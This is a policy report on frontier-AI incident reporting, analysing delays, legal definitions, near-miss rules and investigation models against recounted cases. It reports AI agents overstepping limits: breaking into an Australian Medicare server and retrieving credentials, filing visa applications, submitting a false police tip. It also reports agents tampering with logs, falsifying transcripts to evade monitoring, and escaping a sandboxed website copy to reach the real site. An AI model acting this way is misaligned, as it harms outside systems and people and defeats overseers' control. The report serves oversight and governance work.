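The officer first checks whether the law covers the developer and the model. It may cover a developer but not one of its smaller models, if that model falls below the compute threshold. She then compares the facts of the incident with the events listed in the law. Whether the incident must be reported often depends on a single word, such as "serious" or "injury".

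If the event qualifies, she identifies the moment that starts the reporting period, such as discovery under California law or reasonable belief under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House. She then adds the time allowed and records the time zone. If engineers in San Francisco reach a reasonable belief at 4 p.m. on Monday 3 August, a 72-hour deadline expires at 4 p.m. on Thursday, which is 9 a.m. on Friday in Sydney.

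It helps to divide any delay into three intervals:

- **Occurrence to detection.** The event has happened, but nobody at the developer knows.
- **Detection to decision.** Staff know about the event but have not decided that they must or should report it.
- **Decision to notice.** Somebody drafts the notice, gets it approved and finds out where to send it.

A reporting clock can make staff decide and write faster, but it can't shorten the time before detection.

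### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics, according to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

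Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives dates in Australian eastern time, most of them from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

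OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the incident, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. The delay is usually given as 84 days, counted from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, but it is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

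Staff checked that inbox once a day. They started work on the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That same day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the next day in New York.

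OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The company had also been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary notice. Kwon concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

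OpenAI's wish to check first was understandable, because reporting every suspicion causes false alarms. But the server still had the flaw in September, so an attacker could have used it during the 29 days OpenAI spent checking. Services Australia could also have helped check, since it owned the server.

Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

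### The visa applications

The 20 incomplete visa applications are harder to date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from an opinion site, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), a report in Greek, dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Hoefer gives the same months but no year.

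When Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October, the 19 applications were 38 to 68 days old if the model had filed them in August 2026, or 403 to 433 days old if it had filed them in August 2025. The single application from May was 130 to 160 days old. An incident report that gave only the month would leave the authority similarly unsure how old the incident was.

Anthropic says it found most of its cases through a review of transcripts that began in July. It searched its cybersecurity tests first, then other tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It looked for serious break-ins before milder cases, such as the one involving the visa forms. That order was sensible given the large backlog, but it made the State Department wait because its case was mild.

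Anthropic described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, but the White House task force called the incidents unauthorised and deceptive uses of government and other systems. Anthropic extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. On Friday 9 October, the task force demanded immediate disclosure. Anthropic had contacted officials a day earlier, so the demand can't have prompted Anthropic's notice.

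### The tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to remember someone matching the description in the area at the time. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen webpages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

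The police department's software marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. It also notified the White House.

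The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. Its review of old transcripts explains much of those 72 days but not the last nine. Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but Claude's purpose has no bearing on the delay. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who didn't exist, although a phone call from Anthropic would have stopped them.

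### Where the time went

| Event | Before the developer found it | From then until it gave notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| 19 visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | 38–68 days, or 403–433 if filed in 2025 |

The middle column of figures combines the time spent deciding with the time spent writing and sending. OpenAI probably spent most of that time deciding, because staff wanted more facts and the email was only five paragraphs long.

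A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have cut the Medicare delay from 83 days to 57, and a 24-hour deadline would have cut it to 55. For the Philadelphia tip, the delays would have been 75 and 73 days. The choice between 24 and 72 hours that legislators debate therefore changes a delay of two months or more by two days. If OpenAI had found the Medicare breach within a day and still taken 29 days to give notice, it would have notified Australia after 30 days.

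OpenAI's later conduct suggests that detection can be much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper use of the internet, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but 48 hours is far shorter than 83 days.

Searching old records is slow and expensive by comparison. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 specialised processors. The search goes back to November 2025. By the October hearing, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for Australian cases and found none.

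A law could limit how long incidents go undetected by requiring live monitoring of agents that can reach the internet and a review of each run's records within, say, seven days. With a 24-hour reporting deadline, a victim would then wait about eight days at most for notice of anything the review caught. The developer's reviewers and software could still miss violations, so the authority would also have to test the review by planting known violations in the records.

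### How the legal definitions apply

The table applies the main definitions to these three events and to July's break-in at Hugging Face. Only California's entry for Hugging Face comes from officials. The other entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a regulator or court could disagree. They assume that each set of rules covers the model involved. For the voluntary US practices, "reportable" means that the event fits the definition of a control incident. The table leaves out New York, whose law was not yet in force.

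| Event | California | EU Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) | US practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Not reportable: no death or injury | Arguable: was this cybersecurity breach "serious"? | Arguable: "loss of control" has no definition | Clearly reportable: "significant uninstructed actions" |
| Visa applications | Not reportable: no death or injury | Not reportable: none of the listed harms | Arguable: "loss of control" | Clearly reportable: the agent left the practice form that defined its task |
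| Philadelphia tip | Not reportable: no death or injury | Not reportable: none of the listed harms | Not reportable: no "loss of control", because the instructions allowed forms | Arguable: did the agent break a policy its operator had set? |
| Hugging Face breach | Not reportable, according to officials, though the clause on deception is arguable | Clearly reportable: "serious cybersecurity breach" | Clearly reportable: "loss of control" | Clearly reportable: "significant uninstructed actions" |

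California's law was in force throughout 2026 but probably did not require a report of any of these events. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The officials were clearly right about the parts of the definition that require injury or catastrophe.

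It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies, because it requires no injury. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and outside investigators found falsified transcripts. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived their developer to evade its monitoring. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, since the test measured hacking ability. But the clause also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials could reasonably conclude that agents trying to cheat on a test did not show one.

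GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. This doesn't prove that the company was required to, since a cautious developer may report an event the law doesn't cover. If the duty applied and OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline was 25 July. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 23 July.

The assumption about coverage matters most for OpenAI's cases. OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so the EU's exclusion for research models might apply. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend the reporting duty to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove this uncertainty. Coverage is also uncertain in the Philadelphia case, because Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest. If Claude Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, it is not a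 frontier model under the American definitions, regardless of how it behaves.

In both the visa and Philadelphia cases, a model submitted a false form to a government website. The cases differ under the US practices because of what Anthropic had told each model to do. The visa model had a practice form but went looking for the real one. The Philadelphia model was supposed to act on real webpages, and no rule prohibited it from submitting forms. It would be a strained reading to call a false murder tip "destructive" and therefore a breach of the instructions. A better definition would also cover serious effects on outsiders that the operator did not intend, even if the agent obeyed every rule.

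OpenAI's activity in Australia shows how one kind of research task can produce events of different seriousness. In June its models also reached three other public bodies:

- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, so this is an arguable control incident.
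- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. The material they did download appears to have been public. This is at least a near miss, because a weaker barrier would have let them in.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model made requests through a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to any browser. The system returned internal settings and logs. This is the hardest to classify, since the bureau's own tool gave the model its access.

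A developer that reported only the Medicare breach would hide the pattern. It would be sensible to file one report that covers all four incidents and explains the doubts about each.

### The Medicare breach as a filing

If the EU's Code had applied, it would have required a first report on the Medicare breach by 17 August and an update by 14 September. The example below uses the faster schedule suggested earlier, with filings due 24 hours, 72 hours and 60 days after 12 August, the date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The wording of the filings is invented. The facts come from later accounts, and OpenAI may not have known all of them when each filing was due.

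| Due date (2026) | Filing | What it could have said |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | First notice | "One of our research agents broke into your Medicare statistics server on 19 June, Australian time. That activity has ended, but the flaw it used may still be open. We do not yet know whether it took passwords or personal records. Please keep your logs from June. Our engineer on call can explain the flaw by phone at any hour." |
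| 15 August | Update | "The agent was researching spending on skin medicines and should have used published figures. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote at least one file. We have found no patient records so far. We attach its commands and their times for comparison with your logs. We are checking whether our agents entered other Australian systems." |
| 11 October | Full account | A complete timeline, including the 54 days before detection. The reasons the agent had internet access without a live alarm, and kept trying after a system refused it. The findings on all four public bodies, the changes OpenAI has made, the tests that support them and the questions it could not answer. |

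OpenAI should have sent the first notice to Services Australia's security staff and to the Australian Signals Directorate, and telephoned both. Its actual email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for such reports, so staff there began by checking whether the vulnerability existed. They would probably have moved faster if the first line had said that someone had already exploited it.

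The earlier date would also have left more time to preserve evidence. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, as many organisations do, it would have had 35 days from 13 August to save the record of the break-in, but only two days from 15 September, when it confirmed the flaw.

The update matters because first findings are often wrong. On 10 September OpenAI reported by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately, Services Australia went 18 days without a reason to replace the credentials. It would have been safer for OpenAI to write "We do not yet know" in the first notice and send a correction on the day it found out.

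## Investigating incidents and learning from near misses

OpenAI could have filed a full account of the Medicare breach that explained why the agent kept trying after a server refused it. Other developers could have used that explanation to check their own agents, but only if somebody had read it, tested it against the evidence and sent it to them.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed a similar near miss whose lesson had not reached the plant's operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, understood the problem and urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so by March 1979,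 when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

### From a filed report to a fix

A test in October 2026 illustrates the work that should follow a report. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers. They tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated its staff by name. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they realised what it was, found the real site's IP address and went back twice. The agents harmed nobody, and both organisations voluntarily published accounts.

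If the two had reported to a public office instead, its staff would have had six things to do:

1. **Triage.** The agents had stopped, so this was no emergency. But any evaluator that sets an impossible task could see the same behaviour, which is a good reason to investigate.
2. **Evidence preservation.** Trajectory would hold the agents' transcripts and Epoch the records of its own server. The office should ask both to keep them, because each set is a check on the other.
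3. **Cause analysis.** The impossible task may explain why the agents kept trying, but not why nobody stopped them sooner. Trajectory's account mentions a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave.
4. **Recommendations.** "Supervise agents more carefully" gives nobody anything to check. "Block the live site by its numerical address as well as its name" does.
5. **Tracking of fixes.** A month later, an inspector tries that address from the test machine and confirms that the connection fails.
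6. **Sharing.** The office warns other evaluators that agents may recognise a copied website and go looking for the original.

Causes are harder to identify when several systems are involved. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU reporting guidelines for assuming that a single system causes a single failure. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. An investigator looking for one faulty agent in the Hugging Face breach would have had the same problem, since hundreds of agents took part and influenced each other through messages.

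California's law doesn't require anyone to check the repair, and GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### What nine industries do with reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the broadest comparison of reporting systems for this purpose. It draws on nine US industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim used the literature on these industries and on AI governance to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. They then classified individual systems from seven of the industries, leaving out workplace safety and healthcare because reporting there is too decentralised.

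The table lists the dimensions and applies them to two systems. The entries for California are an interpretation of its law and do not come from the study.

| Dimension | Main options | NASA's aviation system | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, the public, governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services |
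| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Removed before publication | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit, penalties | Publication | Sharing among officials, and fines for large developers that break the law |

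Wei and Heim conclude that systems designed for both learning and accountability are "rare in practice". To learn from a mistake, an agency needs the person who made it to speak freely, which is harder if the agency also wants to identify and punish that person. They therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems. But the separation doesn't have to be complete. In their classification, two voluntary programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, aim at learning but can still lead to regulatory action.

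Wei and Heim's study can't show that reporting makes an industry safer, because they selected industries that already had strong reporting systems and did not compare them with industries that lacked such systems. They also did not weigh costs against benefits. The most precise figures they cite come from a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws on data breaches. Where companies had to report breaches to the state's Attorney General, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states also began to require a report when encrypted data was stolen along with its key, and complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% there. These results support mandatory reporting, but complaints probably fell because firms took more care once they had to report, rather than because they learned from one another's mistakes.

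### Aviation

The FAA's best-known voluntary reporting system dates from 1975. The FAA gave the job of running it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A pilot might, for example, mishear an instruction and climb through another aircraft's altitude without a collision. If she reports this to NASA, its analysts may phone her for details, and they remove her name before publishing the account.

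Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the pilot's report against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn about the climb from radar and find that she broke a rule. Even then, its published policy is not to fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions, including that the mistake was inadvertent, she has had a clean record for the past five years and she reported within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report promptly without excusing recklessness.

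The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, it regularly produces warnings about hazards and has revealed information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people learn from the reports. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented, because aircraft, pilot training and collision-warning equipment also improved over those decades.

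Copying the design doesn't guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might be equally reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details that investigators would need. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

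A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the causes of accidents and has no power to regulate airlines. It lets the airline and manufacturer contribute specialists, who get access to information about the accident in return, but it excludes them from the final analysis. When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the FAA, the government must answer within 90 days, and the NTSB records whether the response was acceptable. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in suits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual findings, so an injured passenger can still use those to prove what happened.

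### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It collects reports of events at member plants and distributes those with lessons for others, an exchange the industry calls operating experience. Its visiting teams also check whether each plant has acted on the reports it received, a check nobody had made for the lesson from Davis-Besse.

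The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three more incident-reporting systems, one each for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally has to set up national reporting before it can join the power plant system. National officials can then filter out events of only local interest.

AI authorities could filter reports in the same way if they recorded the same facts. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. Without common forms, AI reporting could end up like US cybersecurity reporting, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates.

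American nuclear plants have had fewer serious events since the 1980s, but the effect of sharing incident information is unknown because operators also retrained staff and replaced equipment, and regulators became stricter. Sharing was also easier for plant operators than it would be for AI developers, because most operators were utilities with protected territories and had little to lose by telling each other about a faulty valve. An AI developer that explains how its model went wrong may reveal its training methods to competitors.

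### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September 2026 GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara recommends seven changes to the reporting rules for frontier AI. The right-hand column pairs each change with an event or gap described earlier.

| Recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California's law mostly waits for death, injury or catastrophe |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI never meant to release the model that entered the Medicare portal |
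| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders studied mainly one week of the Hugging Face breach |
| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source | Hugging Face announced its breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | A developer may overwrite the version of a model that misbehaved |
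| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Lawyers have good reason to keep reports short |
| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests after repairs, and agents escaped again the next day |

The proposals on independent investigation, safe harbour and near misses are more contentious than those on keeping evidence and repairing faults, which developers have little reason to oppose in principle.

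### Who should investigate

The voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced useful findings, but OpenAI chose the period that outside investigators examined. A company under investigation shouldn't have that choice, since the cause may lie in the weeks it leaves out. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations, as transport boards do.

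Regulators can also investigate incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. But because the Commission can fine OpenAI, the company's engineers may say only what lawyers allow. A board with no power to fine would probably get franker answers, but it would still need legal power to demand records, or developers could refuse to cooperate.

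Critics of a new board could fairly object that most people who understand frontier models already work for the developers. The NTSB's approach offers a partial solution. The developer would supply specialists to explain its systems, while the board's own staff would decide which evidence to collect and write the conclusions. The board could start by investigating perhaps ten cases a year and spot-checking the developers' own investigations of the rest.

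Investigators might also leak dangerous material. They could reduce this risk by examining models on the developer's premises, as the outside team did at OpenAI, and by taking away only their findings.

### What a safe harbour should protect

A safe harbour is a legal promise that prompt, candid reporting will not be used against the reporter in specified ways. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested such protection for AI developers as part of a purpose-built regulatory regime. For a voluntary scheme, it proposed something like a bond, which a developer would pay up front and get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

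Fear of liability seems to suppress reports. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and a company with a legal department may behave differently from a doctor. Firms that fear lawsuits may also write less down, leaving investigators with few records even if the law compelled a report.

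The best argument against a safe harbour is that some developers deserve to be liable. If a company ignored three warnings and its agent then destroyed a hospital's records, a timely confession shouldn't spare it from paying the hospital. But a legislature can protect the report without protecting the conduct, much as aviation law does. The following terms would go a long way towards that:

- The authority may not fine a developer for an inadvertent failure that it reports within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened.
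- Courts may not admit the report as evidence, but they may still admit logs, transcripts and testimony about the same events.
- Victims keep their right to compensation.
- The developer loses the protection if it hid or destroyed evidence, acted recklessly or failed to make a repair it had promised.

OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach and Anthropic's notice of the false Philadelphia tip both came too late to qualify. But Anthropic would have qualified by calling within three days of finding the tip, no matter how long it took to find it. A fifth condition should therefore require reasonable monitoring, because the safe harbour would otherwise reward developers for not looking for incidents.

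GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, and near misses are the obvious place to start. Nobody is harmed in a near miss, so the public gives up little by not punishing a developer that reports one. Wei and Heim found agreement in the literature that self-reported near misses should not lead to punishment. The pilot's organisers should consider whether reports arrive sooner and explain causes better, not just how many arrive, because an increase might only mean that more agents were misbehaving.

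### The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchange

Developers already share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, under a voluntary agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the first phase. They may share three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise a model, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents.

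The information-sharing agreement has advantages over a mandatory report. An engineer who discovers a new way around a model's safeguards can tell people at other companies who know how to block it. The Forum has set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It reports that the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the details were unclear, both on how the agreement works and on how members use it.

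Nobody outside the group can tell what a member has chosen not to share. The agreement also may not cover some important failures. For example, the open internet connection at Irregular was a flaw in a contractor's test network, and a member could reasonably doubt whether it counted as a flaw in a model. In its slides for NIST's workshop, the Forum said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", so its exchange can't replace notifying a public authority.

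The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandates would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. Its members have an interest in this conclusion, since they would have to write the reports, but the danger is real. However, Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting so that each catches some of what the others miss.

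Wider sharing could also help attackers. With a software flaw, the usual practice is to withhold the details until the maker has fixed it. That works less well for a model's tendency to break rules, which developers may be able to reduce but not remove, so the details could stay secret indefinitely. Giving different readers different versions would be better. The public could learn what happened and how often, other developers could learn how the agent got out, and only investigators would see the working attack code and full transcripts.

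### A near-miss rule and its workload

Near misses matter because they are much more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. Hoefer notes that developers could also use a large body of reports to learn which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, and spend less time on them.

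These ratios don't transfer directly to AI agents. Wei and Heim define a near miss by the absence of harm, whereas the US agencies ask whether an agent broke its operator's controls. The Epoch event harmed nobody, so it is a near miss by Wei and Heim's definition. By the agencies' test it was arguably a full control incident, since the agents attacked a real website.

A rule also has to be precise. When US requirements on vehicle defects were vague, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the very faults at issue. The rule suggested earlier, with prompt reports of the closest calls and a regular summary of the rest, could read:

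1. The developer reports within 72 hours if an agent took an uninstructed step towards acting on an outside system and no more than one safeguard remained to stop it.
2. A safeguard counts only if the developer has tested it successfully in the past 30 days.
3. The developer puts events with the same cause into one report.
4. It summarises all other near misses every three months, giving the number, the causes, the safeguards that worked and the total hours that agents ran.

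If an agent finds an open route to the internet and only a monitor stops it, the developer must report promptly. If another agent tries a blocked address with three tested barriers still ahead of it, the event goes in the summary. Comparing records requires the running hours, because 200 events in a million hours is a much better record than 100 events in 100,000 hours.

The workload depends mostly on how many events pass this screen. Suppose six developers' monitors each flag 1,000 uninstructed actions a day:

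6 × 1,000 × 365 = 2,190,000 events a year.

The receiving office has 20 analysts, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviews, or 30,000 hours in all. If a review takes three hours, the office can handle 10,000 reports a year. Developers would exceed that capacity if they sent more than about 0.46% of flagged events. These figures are illustrative.

| Share of events sent | Reports a year | Review hours | Analysts needed |
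|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,190 | 6,570 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 10,950 | 32,850 | 22 |
| 1% | 21,900 | 65,700 | 44 |
| 10% | 219,000 | 657,000 | 438 |

At 1%, the office would fall behind by 11,900 reports in its first year, and an urgent warning could sit unread among them. Even at 0.1%, it would run out of capacity in a little over two years if the number of flagged events doubled annually.

Reports will also arrive in bursts. If a faulty test led 700 agents to misbehave and the developer filed a report for each, reviewing them would take 2,100 hours, or more than three weeks of the whole office's time. Under the third clause, the developer would file one report. An analyst could spend 40 hours on it and probably learn more than the office would from 700 separate reviews.

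A strict screen will discard some important events. Suppose one flagged event in 10,000 reveals a serious new weakness, which makes 219 a year, and the 0.1% screen catches 80% of them. The office would receive 175 and miss the other 44. Checking discarded events at random is unlikely to find those, because a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 2% chance of including one. The office would do better to examine events that narrowly failed the screen, and to plant some known violations to see whether developers forward them.

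Extending the rule to every business that uses agents would overwhelm the office even with good screening. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If 100,000 of these tools each produced one report a year, the office would need 200 analysts. Deployers should therefore send near misses to the developer, which can group them by cause. Consumers already do much the same. In a European Commission poll, 81% of those with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. Deployers would still need a way to report directly to the office when the developer ignores them.

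## Supervising developers and enforcing the rules

A supervisor checks during ordinary business whether firms follow the rules and keep their own promises. It can't watch everything, so it compares a firm's account with evidence the firm didn't write, such as a supplier's bills, and tests the most important controls itself. An office is already doing this kind of testing if it plants known violations in a developer's records to see whether the developer forwards them.

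American AI law mostly lacks a systematic way to verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique of California's law by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the state has no such system. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have had decades to develop better ways to check compliance.

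### How supervisors check banks and nuclear plants

Federal examiners work on the largest American banks all year, often from the banks' own offices. They read internal documents, interview staff and test samples of loans or payments. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank to fix it, and they can follow up with a binding order, a fine or the removal of an executive. Their findings are confidential, which helps bankers speak openly but also prevents outsiders from telling whether the examiners are doing their job.

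British financial regulators can bring in expertise they lack. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA or the PRA can order a review of a bank by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either approves the bank's choice of reviewer or appoints one itself. The bank pays either way, and the regulator gets the report. However, the reviewer answers only the regulator's questions and may hope to win ordinary work from the bank later.

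The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at power plants. Its long-standing rules require the operator to give them an office and immediate access to the plant, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors read the operators' logs and watch them test safety equipment. The NRC publishes most of their reports, and it can fine the operator or order the plant to shut down. But a few inspectors can look at only a small part of a plant, and they must be able to recognise the problems they come across.

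Britain also holds individuals responsible. Since 2016, banks have had to tell the regulators what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not made sure that the supplier running the system was ready for the move. The case took five years, so the threat of a fine probably does more good than the fine itself, because it makes managers question their suppliers' assurances earlier. A legislature could quickly copy this rule for AI, because it takes no technical expertise to name one executive to answer for containing agents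 and another for protecting model weights.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2002 the NRC discovered that it had let a badly damaged reactor keep running at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. By 2001 the agency knew that nozzles in the lids of similar reactors were cracking and could leak acidic cooling water. It wanted inspections by the end of the year and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for its inspection. The operator, FirstEnergy, argued that the plant could safely run until its next refuelling, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the cooling water.

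Acid deposits had been building up on the lid for years. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about some of them but did not recognise the danger, and FirstEnergy had given the agency inaccurate information about the company's own inspections. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had decided to wait largely because it wanted to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

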